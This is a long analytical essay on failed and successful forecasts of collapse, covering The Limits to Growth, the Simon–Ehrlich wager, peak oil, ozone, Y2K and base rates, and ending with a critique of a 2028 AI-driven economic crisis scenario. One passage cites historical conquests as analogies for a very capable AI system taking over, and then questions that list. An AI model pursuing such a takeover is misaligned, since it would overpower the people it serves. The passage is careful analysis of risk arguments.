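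The error probably comes from a table in the original book. For each resource, the authors took the known reserves and worked out how long they would last if use kept growing at its current rate. If use starts at C a year and grows at rate r, the total after T years is C(e^(rT) − 1)/r. The reserves equal sC, where s is the number of years they would last at constant use. When the total equals the reserves,

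T = ln(rs + 1)/r

Known oil reserves would have lasted 31 years at constant consumption, and 20 years, until 1990, if consumption grew by 3.9% a year. The same calculation gave 9 years for gold and 15 for tin. But the table also repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves, which gave 50 years for oil, and *The Limits to Growth* said that real availability would depend on costs, technology and substitution.

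Known reserves understate what is in the ground, because companies stop looking once they have found enough for the next few decades. The table in The Limits to Growth listed 455 billion barrels of oil. The world has since burned more than a trillion, and proved reserves are now about 1.7 trillion. According to The New York Review of Books, the economist Carl Kaysen objected at the time that the important limits to growth are social, political and economic rather than physical, and have to do with the cost of using resources.

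*The Limits to Growth* also calculated that the 7 billion people it projected for 2000 would need about 3 billion hectares of cropland if yields stayed the same, but that doubling yields would make most of the extra land unnecessary. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* reports that cropland has grown only from 1.4 to 1.5 billion hectares since 1960. It grew so little because farmers raised yields with better seed and more fertiliser.

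*The Limits to Growth* did make one claim about prices. It predicted that if demand kept growing exponentially, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years, or by about 2070.

### Critics put the missing responses back

Robert Boyd published the simplest test in *Science* in August 1972. He took Forrester's World2 and added one stock, technology, which grew over time. More technology meant more food from the same land, and less resource use and pollution for the same output. He also made births fall further as living standards rose. With these changes, the collapse disappeared, population levelled off and living standards kept rising.

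Boyd was showing that World2 couldn't settle the argument between optimists and pessimists, because the future it produced depended on whose assumptions it was given. He didn't offer his own result as a forecast. In the same month, Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries published a similar exercise in *Nature*, in which they gave World2 a society that reacts to its own problems. They wrote in the title that social feedback "may give hope for the future".

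A group at the University of Sussex tested World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973). The Meadows team had added most of its new technologies as single steps, such as a doubling of farm yields in 1975. The Sussex group instead let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve by around 1 or 2% a year. With enough of this continuing progress, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

Steadily reducing the resources needed for each unit of output can prevent exhaustion, whereas a single reduction only delays it if output keeps growing. Suppose that output grows at rate g while the resources needed per unit fall at rate q. If q is larger than g, total use over all future time is C/(q − g), where C is present annual use. A stock worth s years of present use then never runs out, provided that q − g is at least 1/s. World3 has about 250 years' worth of resources in 1970, so q needs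 to exceed g by only 0.4 percentage points a year. A single step that halves the resources needed per unit has the same effect as doubling s, which delays exhaustion by at most 17 years if output is growing at 4% a year.

The condition requires q to exceed g by only a small margin, but permanently, so it is harder to meet than it looks. With output growing at 4%, efficiency would have to improve by 4.4% every year. The condition is easier to meet in World3, where resource use per person is assumed to level off as people become rich, so efficiency gains have less growth to offset.

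The Sussex group also objected to lumping all pollution into one worldwide total. Hecox explains that several critics expected pollution to become intolerable in particular places first, and people there to demand action. A model with only a global figure can't represent a city cleaning up its air in response to local pollution.

Nordhaus's attack on Forrester, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", also appeared in 1973. Its stated target was World2, but Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, thinks it was clearly aimed at the later book as well. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had drawn none of the model's relationships from data. He then showed that simple changes to the assumptions about population, technological progress or the substitution of other inputs for resources dramatically changed the future the model predicted.

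These tests undermine one of the strongest claims in *The Limits to Growth*, that even large changes in the numbers wouldn't alter the pattern of overshoot and collapse, because the pattern came from the structure of the feedback loops. When the critics added loops to that structure, the pattern went away.

### Cost and delay

The tests don't show that the added responses would work in the real world. In the critics' reruns, progress cost the model's economy nothing, but the Meadows team thought the cost of progress was a large part of the problem. The book gave the example of a sugar-beet plant cleaning up its waste water. Removing the first 30% of the organic waste cost less than $1 a pound, but each further pound cost more than $20 beyond 65% and $60 at 95%. *Limits to the Growth Debate* replies that the study was also wrong about the cost of environmental control, though a steep rise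 near 100% is hard to dispute.

The World3 modelers also argued that a society may notice a problem too late to prevent the worst of it. Hecox, who accepts that World3 contains no social adaptation, finds that the critics never explained why they could ignore this lag. The modelers admitted the omission, saying that they hadn't tried to model how people would behave once a collapse had begun and that each run was valid only up to the point where growth ended.

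Forrester replied to Nordhaus in 1974. According to *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025), he accused Nordhaus of treating curved relationships as straight lines and of comparing quantities in different units. He also said the work was meant to explore policies, not to forecast particular values. That is true of much of the work, but *American Scientist* points out that the book also made blunt statements about the future, and that Forrester used his results to advise Congress to curtail investment in industry and food production.

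World3 has more than 400 constants and table entries, with no analysis of how errors in them would affect the results. Some of the choices are easy to overlook, such as multiplying the effects of food, health care, pollution and crowding on life expectancy rather than adding them. Multiplying means that a very low value for one can outweigh good values for the rest.

The most useful run for judging the dispute is the Meadows team's own 2004 World3 scenario with twice the original resources and exceptionally fast technological progress that has to be paid for. In Guliyeva and colleagues' summary, the rising cost eventually causes industrial output to decline, but there is no collapse. Including a stabilizer at a realistic cost therefore produces a result between the standard run and the critics' reruns. Pollution remains the harder case for the critics, because a shortage of ore immediately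 raises somebody's costs, while a polluter may never have to pay for the damage.

### Fifty years of data

Turner (2008) compared three of the book's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the data matched the standard run most closely. Newspapers and defenders of the book have often cited this as evidence that the collapse in that scenario is on schedule.

Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the comparison using the 2004 model, ten variables and data available in 2019. (She published the results in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington.) She expected the standard run to fit best again, but the closest matches were the run with doubled resources, which ends in a steep collapse, and the run with fast technological progress, which ends in a moderate decline. The data couldn't separate these two, and were close to all four scenarios she tested, including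 one in which the world stabilises without collapse. She warns that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

Nebel and colleagues (2023) recalibrated the model by adjusting 35 of its parameters to match eight sets of data. The new results fall between the standard run and the run with doubled resources, and still show a collapse caused by resource depletion. With 35 adjustable parameters, a good fit to smooth growth curves is to be expected, and it can't confirm the part of the model that produces the downturn.

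A model can predict growth correctly and still be wrong about how it ends, as von Foerster's curve was. World3 shows this especially clearly because of how it treats extraction. While at least 60% of the resources remain, extraction takes a constant 5% of capital, so the mechanism behind the collapse has no effect. In the 1992 scenario, the world was still well above that level in 1990. Most of Turner's data therefore come from a period in which the model would have behaved almost identically without that mechanism.

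A better test would measure the mechanism itself. If World3 is right, the share of the world's capital going into mines, wells and power supply should climb steeply before industrial output falls. According to Resilience, the standard run shows industrial output falling from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s, so the years that can test the model have only just begun. A late peak wouldn't refute it, because The Limits to Growth said that the exact timing was not meaningful.

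### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Prices can be used to test the argument without waiting for 2070. By the late 1970s they seemed to support the pessimists. Nordhaus (1992) lists soaring oil prices after 1973 among the reasons people were so eager to follow the debate over limits.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had predicted mass famines in *The Population Bomb*, accepted together with the scientists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich and his partners would pay it if they cost less.

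The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Together they lost about 58% of their value, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Some of the fall in prices came from the balancing loops Simon was counting on. Telephone companies began to replace copper wire with glass fibre, for example, and drinks companies used aluminium instead of tin-plated steel. But a cartel that had held up the price of tin also collapsed in 1985, and the bet had begun near the top of a commodity boom.

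The bet's outcome depends heavily on its starting date. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten. Pooley and Tupy (2020) did the same with prices measured in hours of work, and found that Simon would have won about seven times in ten. Their measure shows whether workers can afford more metal, which matters for living standards, but wages can rise for reasons unrelated to the scarcity of metals.

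Mines take years to open, so one would expect long swings in metal prices. A high price brings in new supply years later, the price falls, companies stop investing, and eventually there is another shortage. A ten-year bet may fall in either the rising or the falling half of a swing. Simon's win is decent evidence that scarcity provokes a response, but it doesn't establish that metals will always get cheaper.

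The wager also covered only things that people buy and sell. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed another bet, on fifteen trends that included global temperature and carbon dioxide in the air. Simon declined, saying he would bet on human welfare but not on such physical conditions.

### Peak oil and shale

The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that oil production in the United States would peak between 1965 and 1970. The later mathematical form of his method is the logistic equation, in which cumulative production is the growing stock and U, the total amount of oil that will ever be produced, replaces the carrying capacity. Annual production therefore peaks when half of U has been produced. Hubbert got 1965 by assuming U was 150 billion barrels and 1970 by assuming it was 200 billion, so raising U by a third delayed the forecast peak by only five years.

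US production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and Hubbert became famous. He also expected world production to peak at 12.5 billion barrels a year in about 2000, but the world produced roughly twice that much in 2000 and production was still rising. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that production of conventional oil would start to decline before 2010. Oil was selling for less than $15 a barrel at the time, and the price reached $147 in July 2008.

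At that price it was worth drilling sideways through shale and cracking the rock with high-pressure water, a combination that Texas gas drillers had spent years developing. US production rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, far above the 1970 peak. The amount of oil worth extracting depends on the price and on what drillers know how to do. Both had changed, but Hubbert's equation treats U as a fixed limit.

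The forecasters were partly right. The International Energy Agency later dated a peak in conventional crude to about 2008, close to Campbell and Laherrère's forecast. US production fell for most of the 38 years after 1970, despite the high prices of the 1970s, because importing oil was usually cheaper than producing more at home. The price loop did eventually restore American production, but it took decades.

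Shale also illustrates the problem of pollution, which ended growth in World3's run with doubled resources. The high price made more oil available, and people burned it. This relieved the shortage but added to the danger from carbon dioxide, which most of them paid nothing to emit.

### Running AI through World3

Guliyeva and colleagues (2025) used the 2004 version of World3 to estimate how the growth of AI might affect the environment. They assumed that a share of the world's industrial output goes to AI, and calculated the resulting pollution from the carbon emissions and electronic waste of data centres. In their calculation, pollution per unit of spending falls as technology improves, but only to a minimum level. They added this pollution to the model's existing pollution from industry and farming and changed nothing else.

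Compared with the standard run, pollution peaks later and about 4% higher, and it is 45% higher in 2100. Humanity's ecological footprint, which measures the land needed for farming, cities and absorbing pollution, is about 11% larger in 2100. The authors call this a proof of concept and warn that some of their inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The direction of the result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since the model adds a source of pollution and pollution rises. The model leaves out any effect of AI on labour productivity, land use or resource depletion, as well as any savings AI might bring in other industries. Spending on AI can fall in the model if industrial output falls, but expensive electricity can't slow the construction of data centres, and a shortage of chips can't make companies use them more efficiently.

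## Policy prompted by warnings, and what failed forecasts prove

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most spray cans and refrigerators in 1974, destroy it. People who bought hairspray didn't pay for this damage, and no price rose as the ozone thinned, so the correction had to come mostly from governments.

Policy can act as a balancing loop:

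- harm → (+) public attention → (+) political decisions → (+) enforcement → (−) harm

The balancing loop starts late if people respond only after the harm occurs. A warning can start it earlier, because people then respond to harm they expect. But if the response works, the harm never arrives and the forecast looks wrong. Sociologists call this a self-defeating prophecy. A failed forecast may therefore have helped prevent the harm, as the forecaster intended.

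Many warnings don't lead to action. *Learning from the past in moving to the future* (2023) divides a weather warning system into knowledge of the risk, monitoring, communication and the ability to respond, and finds the largest gaps in the last two. Indian forecasters warned Myanmar about Cyclone Nargis two days before it struck in 2008, but about 138,000 people died or disappeared. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (2026), a review of early warning systems, also identifies shortages of money and political will as weaknesses. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats a judgement from the agency's earlier case studies of hazards, that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of information.

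An auditor can't fix a catastrophe narrative just by adding that governments would step in, because each causal link in that feedback loop needs its own evidence.

It's also hard to tell afterwards whether a response was needed. In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) tells a parable about a German town that hired rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000. When no rats came in the new century, the city fathers complained that they had paid a fortune for nothing. But a town with excellent rat preventers would look the same afterwards as a town that never had a rat problem. Telling them apart requires examining the rats' breeding places or finding a town that hired nobody.

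### Ozone: evidence that a danger was averted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. The original cuts would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the atmosphere, but later amendments turned them into a near-complete ban.

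Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated the world without this regulation. They let emissions of CFCs and similar chemicals grow by 3% a year, about half the growth rate of the early 1970s, and ran a model of the atmosphere to 2065. In the model, ozone loss could change temperatures and winds, which could in turn change the ozone.

By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065, 67%. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because changes in the winds had cooled the air enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole to begin there. By 2060 the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

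These numbers show what the chemicals could do, but they probably exaggerate the difference the Montreal Protocol made. The simulation has emissions growing 3% a year, which multiplies them by ten between 1987 and 2065. Like the projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases, it assumes that nobody reacts. In reality, rising skin cancer and failing crops would surely have led to some treaty before 2065. A late treaty would not have prevented overshoot, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years and would have kept damaging ozone for decades after production stopped.

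The best evidence that the danger was real doesn't depend on the simulation. Newman and colleagues point out that laboratory measurements, atmospheric observations and models had firmly established the link between CFCs and ozone loss. Serious damage had begun before the treaty took effect, and the Antarctic hole was worse than the models of the time had predicted. After production fell, chlorine in the atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and started to decline, and the ozone layer stopped thinning. Researchers could therefore check the cause, the early harm and the effect of the response separately.

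Scientists could also check whether the ban was being enforced. In 2018 they reported that CFC-11, one of the banned gases, was disappearing from the air more slowly than it should have been. They traced much of the excess gas to eastern China, and emissions dropped soon afterwards.

Richard Stolarski, a co-author of the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the protocol to work as well as it did. It had some unusual advantages, since a few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and anyone with the right instruments could detect cheating by measuring the air. A warning about a different danger can be just as sound and get a much weaker response.

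### The year-2000 bug: evidence that a danger was overstated

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called the bug "a worldwide collective crisis" in its report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Some people stored tinned food because they expected payrolls, lifts and power stations to fail together on 1 January 2000.

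Americans spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, and one journalist estimated that the world spent $500 billion. After midnight, some Medicare payments were late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the committee judged the effort justified and said the good results at home were to be expected, but it found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

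Many other countries had done much less about the Y2K bug, and the economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, uses them as a comparison group. Italy's official body for the bug did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. In November 1999 a semi-official British group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Europe reached midnight hours before New York and had no serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few or no problems.

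The committee gave several explanations. Outsiders had known little about how automated other countries were, and had underestimated how much repair work those countries did in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies had helped to prepare the countries where they operated. Late starters could use American tools and experience, and some organisations turned their clocks back or switched to manual operation.

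Quiggin doubts that latecomers could have "piggybacked" on American work if the danger required checking vast numbers of individual devices. If they could, he adds, Australia should have done the same. His objection is strong for software that an Italian bank had written for itself, but weaker for a program used worldwide, which its supplier has to fix only once. Also, not every country can wait for another to go first.

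Some failures also went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said there had been more problems overseas than the press reported, because many people were embarrassed. Embarrassed people could have hidden small failures such as billing errors, but hardly one as large as a national blackout.

Some of the evidence was available before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their software was already handling the new dates. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin argues that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. Tests of chips built into machines also suggested that failures would be rare. Late in 1998 experts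 had projected that 2 to 3% of these chips would fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 the projection was 0.001%.

The case for the repairs is strongest for critical systems that relied on correct dates. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations helped set up, said that the bug would have disrupted daily life in many places if nobody had dealt with it. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that organisations had to repair these critical systems. A software engineer replied that colleagues had found faults affecting laboratories that tested samples from millions of patients, where a backlog would have been dangerous.

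So the bug was a real danger to some systems, and the forecasts overstated it for most others. Forecasters of general collapse had also left out a balancing loop, which Quiggin calls "fix on failure":

- failures → (+) repairs and manual workarounds → (−) failures

More than 70% of American companies had a year-2000 fault before the date arrived, and the public noticed almost none of them. Staff could fix the faults as they appeared because most were small and separate, and a late payroll can wait a day for a programmer. The same approach would be a poor plan for an aircraft, where a fault in flight may not be able to wait for repair.

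No government seriously compared the costs and benefits, so it remains unclear how much of the money was wasted. The people involved had little reason to want such a comparison. Anyone who argued for doing less risked being blamed if something broke. If nothing broke, those who had argued for doing more could credit the repairs. Umpleby describes the manager of a large British project who privately expected small effects but didn't tell his worried superiors because he needed their support. Such incentives can lead people to exaggerate a warning even when everyone involved believes there is some danger.

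### What twenty failed forecasts would imply

Many predicted collapses never happened, so perhaps we should expect predictions of AI catastrophe to fail too. This argument relies on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an online reply to the economist Robin Hanson's doubts about AI doom, defends estimates based on historical trends. The commenter complains that critics call these estimates arbitrary but appeal only to uncertainty and offer no other basis for a number.

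That's a fair complaint. A forecaster who rejects every comparison with the past can make any story sound plausible.

Suppose, then, that someone has collected 20 forecasts of collapse, and none came true. The simple frequency is zero, but 20 cases can't establish that the next forecast is certain to fail. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, gives a less extreme estimate. Let p be the unknown chance that a forecast comes true, and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each value of p by that chance and taking the average gives

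∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If s of the n forecasts had come true, the answer would be (s + 1)/(n + 2). For none in 20, it's (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 4.5%.

Most people wouldn't board a plane with a 4.5% chance of crashing, so even this record wouldn't justify ignoring the next warning. By the same rule, the chance that at least one of the next ten forecasts comes true is 10/31, or about 32%.

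The rule depends on its starting assumption. With no cases it gives 50%, which is far too high for the collapse of civilisation. Someone who starts with a lower figure will also end with a lower one. A larger problem is that the answer depends on which forecasts go into the list.

### Choosing the list

Von Foerster's doomsday forecast and Ehrlich's famine forecasts are famous partly because they failed. A list of famous failures excludes successful forecasts by definition, so it can't show how often forecasts of catastrophe fail.

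Two studies of such lists gave very different results from the hypothetical 0 in 20. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation of health or environmental risks. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Only four met their test for a false alarm: the 1976 US swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight.

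Hansen and Tickner used a strict test, though. To count as a false alarm, a warning had to have led to regulation, and scientists had to have at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk didn't exist. They excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which most people would call a false alarm, because no regulator had acted on it. The four cases also can't show what share of all warnings are false, because the search began with alleged false alarms. The study does show how unreliable the critics' lists were.

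The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better starting point, a collection of 31 public warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had published in 1977. Whoever chose the cases couldn't have known how all of them would look decades later. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Laplace's rule then gives an estimated 58% chance that a similar warning is valid.

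Applying that 58% to AI would be a mistake, because the warnings concerned hazards such as DDT and thalidomide, which can be dangerous without threatening civilisation. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often valid than those from government agents or campaigners, while the amount of newspaper hype made no difference. The source of a warning can therefore help in judging its quality, though there are exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who wrote about DDT as a journalist.

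Even a complete list of collapse forecasts would need sorting, because the forecasts are of different kinds. Von Foerster extended a curve, *The Limits to Growth* compared policies, and the Ebola projection was a warning about inaction. Scoring them all as plain predictions that failed ignores these differences.

Failed forecasts may also share a mistake. Many population forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s, for example, left out the same fall in birth rates, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to many.

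With invented numbers, small changes to the original list shift the estimate a good deal:

| Change to the list | Forecasts that came true | Estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 4.5% |
| Leave out 8 warnings that prompted an effective response | 0 of 12 | 7.1% |
| Count forecasts with the same error once, leaving 5 | 0 of 5 | 14.3% |
| Add 3 forecasts that came true | 3 of 23 | 16% |

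A forecaster predicting what will happen in a world that usually responds to warnings is right to include the warnings that worked. They should be left out when deciding whether to respond, because their good outcomes include the effects of responding. A government that relaxed CFC controls because the ozone forecasts had "failed" would be ignoring the effect of the controls themselves.

A more basic difficulty is that a different stabilizer ended each danger. Parents chose smaller families, manufacturers replaced copper, and programmers fixed payroll software. None of these responses protects civilisation from dangers in general. Quiggin contrasts the rush to fix the year-2000 bug with climate change, where decades of research haven't moved governments to vigorous action. A failed forecast is relevant to AI only if a response like the one that made it fail would also counter the danger from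 AI.

### The missing records of extinction

If a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the same survivorship bias distorts estimates of natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Anyone who studies the geological record lives on a planet where no such event prevented observers from existing, so catastrophes that destroy observers will look rarer than they are.

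A toy model makes the effect clear. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and Q the chance that observers survive it. Among all the possible histories that still contain observers at the end, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the share is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The catastrophe occurs in half of all histories, but only one surviving history in eleven has a record of it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), a forerunner of the 2010 paper, uses this kind of model and measures the bias by dividing the true chance by the apparent one, which gives 5.5 in this example.

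Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors see fewer catastrophes but denies that this should change their estimate. Suppose that a supervolcano erupts before each generation with chance P, and that life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. Someone in generation n looks back and finds k eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of any particular history like this is

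(PQ)ᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The factor Qᵏ doesn't depend on P, so it doesn't affect which value of P is best supported. The remaining factor, Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, is the same as for a coin that lands heads k times in n flips, so the best-supported value of P is k/n. Thomas explains that two effects cancel. Given that life survived, the record probably shows too few eruptions, but long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.

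The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Defenders of the correction can compare survivors to someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that the comparison works only if the size of the holes is unrelated to the fish in the pond. But survival depends heavily on how often volcanoes erupt. His argument seems sound for the toy model, although *Anthropic Shadow* was right that the record of survivors contains fewer disasters.

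The dispute over what human survival proves matters little for AI. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, which may well show that natural extinction events are rare, but for almost all of that time there were no computers. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, which is a good reason not to use human survival as proof against forecasts of one. But most failed forecasts of collapse predicted famine, shortage or economic ruin, which would have left plenty of people to record them, so missing records can't explain away those failures.

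### The list of harms that did happen

People who worry about AI cite their own precedents. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, and Spain later took over an empire of millions. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to govern much of India. Brown tree snakes reached Guam in the 1940s, probably on a cargo ship, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. In each case a newcomer with some decisive advantage overwhelmed whatever had kept the existing system stable, and a very capable AI system might do the same.

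This list has the same defect as a list of failed doomsdays, because its compilers chose the cases after learning how they ended. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, hoping to repeat the Spanish success in Mexico. Only four members of the expedition reached Mexico City, eight years later, and nobody cites Narváez as a model of takeover. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war, when disease had already weakened the Inca. So the conquests show that a small group can take over a large society, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

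Environmental history more directly refutes the claim that warnings always fail. The edie article *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists the results of neglected warnings in the European Environment Agency's first set of case studies, from hundreds of thousands of deaths caused by asbestos to the collapse of fisheries in Canada. The agency also looked for false alarms and found none strong enough to include, though it suggested the year-2000 bug for later study. Its cases are not a random sample either, but they show that some warnings were correct.

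The details in both lists are more useful than the totals. Guam's birds had no experience of a snake that climbed trees at night, so the usual balancing loop between predator and prey couldn't protect them. Small firms survived January 2000 because their computers failed in ways that people could repair. An auditor can ask whether an AI danger would leave time for repairs, or would be as unfamiliar to its victims as the snake was to the birds.

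Forecasters have repeatedly omitted important responses to the problems they described, so anyone auditing a forecast should look for missing ones. But failed forecasts don't justify taking all warnings less seriously. Some failed because people believed them and acted, which would be less likely if people habitually gave warnings less weight. Someone who cites the ozone layer or the year-2000 bug as a reason not to worry about AI should therefore name the response that prevented the predicted harm, identify an equivalent for AI, and show that it would take effect in time.

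## Layoffs and falling demand: the 2028 economic crisis scenario

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is a scenario written as a report to investors from June 2028. CitriniResearch, which writes about financial markets, published it in February 2026 and developed the idea with Alap Shah, who wrote two companion pieces. In the scenario, AI works as well as its supporters hoped, and this wrecks the economy. By June 2028, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

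CitriniResearch calls this a scenario, not a prediction, and says it is certain that some of it won't happen. A wrong date or share price therefore wouldn't count for much against the scenario. The mechanism, which CitriniResearch describes as a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake", matters more.

### The loop

The story starts with better AI. Companies need fewer office workers and lay some off. Those workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them lose revenue, and to protect their profits they buy more AI:

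- AI capability → (+) layoffs → (−) consumer spending → (+) company sales → (−) pressure on profit margins → (+) spending on AI → (+) AI capability

This loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. CitriniResearch uses "negative" to mean harmful, but in engineering a negative feedback loop is a balancing loop, so it would itself be the brake.

The scenario also contains a shorter loop that doesn't need demand to fall, and could run all through a boom:

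- layoffs → (+) money saved on wages → (+) spending on AI → (+) layoffs

Finance then speeds up the decline. People who lose well-paid jobs miss loan payments, and lenders who take losses lend less. In the scenario, defaults begin in 2027 among software companies whose owners bought them with borrowed money. By mid-2028 investors are worrying about the $13 trillion US mortgage market.

In CitriniResearch's scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary consumer spending by 3 to 4%, because high earners do so much of the spending. CitriniResearch gives no figure for how many further layoffs the lower sales would cause. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the loop gain, which determines whether the layoffs would keep growing or die out.

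### The stabilizers CitriniResearch rejects

The scenario is better than many catastrophe stories because it names several possible stabilizers and explains why each one fails.

| Stabilizer | Why it fails in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Falling demand makes companies cut AI spending | AI replaces wages, so AI budgets grow while total costs shrink |
| Lower interest rates | They make borrowing easier but don't make human work any scarcer |
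| Unemployment benefits and other automatic support | They suit temporary job losses, and tax receipts are 12% below the official projection |
| New jobs | AI can do most of the new work, and the rest pays much less |
| Legislation | Politicians argue over two proposals while the crisis gets worse |

The reason in the first row is a good one. CitriniResearch imagines a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so a recession gives it more reason to replace staff with AI.

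But the scenario doesn't follow where the money in this example goes next. Workers lost $30 million in wages. Half of that went to AI suppliers, and the other half became profit or lower prices. Shareholders, customers or the electricians who wire data centres will spend some of it, which weakens the loop by that amount.

The argument about interest rates confuses individual job losses with falling total spending, which is what the long loop depends on. A rate cut can't give a product manager her job back, but it can raise total spending by persuading other people to buy cars and houses. CitriniResearch would need to show that nobody wants to borrow or that rates have no room left to fall. In its own scenario, the ten-year government bond still yields 3.2% in early 2027, suggesting that rates could fall further.

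The scenario is most persuasive when it argues that new jobs won't make up for the lost ones. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for 20 years. Those new jobs went to people because only people could do them. If AI can learn new jobs as quickly as people can, the historical pattern is a poor guide. Even so, the displaced workers in the story still earn something. One former manager goes from $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver, so she keeps a quarter of her income and some of her spending.

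In the scenario, benefits and legislation fail mainly because of delay. CitriniResearch mentions that the US government accepted deficits of 15% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, but says people understood those to be temporary. That may explain why a permanent programme would be hard to pass, but it's a weaker reason to expect no emergency payments when unemployment is at 10% in a presidential election year.

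### What the scenario leaves out

The largest omission is lower prices, which is odd because the story is full of them. AI agents cancel unused subscriptions, find cheaper insurance and push the commission of a home buyer's agent from 2.5–3% to below 1%. CitriniResearch counts all this as revenue that companies lose. But someone who buys a $500,000 house and pays 1% instead of 2.5% has $7,500 left to spend on something else. Cheaper production can also create a balancing loop:

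- layoffs → (−) production costs → (+) prices → (−) purchases → (−) layoffs

The loop has three minus signs. It is strong when companies pass their savings on to customers and customers respond by buying much more.

The scenario also contains little about the price of computing. Its chip factories run at more than 95% of capacity, and one manufacturer has sold all the gas turbines it can make until 2040. Shortages like these normally raise prices, but in the scenario AI gets cheaper every quarter.

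Falling wages appear in the scenario only as another harm. They do reduce spending, but they also make people cheaper to employ compared with AI, which could save some jobs.

### Citadel Securities' reply

Citadel Securities (2026) replied to the scenario in the same month. The company trades shares and bonds with large investors, and it wrote the reply for professional clients, with a notice that the material isn't investment research. Both Citadel Securities and CitriniResearch, which also writes for investors, have a commercial interest in how their clients see the market. That is a reason to check the arguments on both sides rather than rely on how confident either company sounds.

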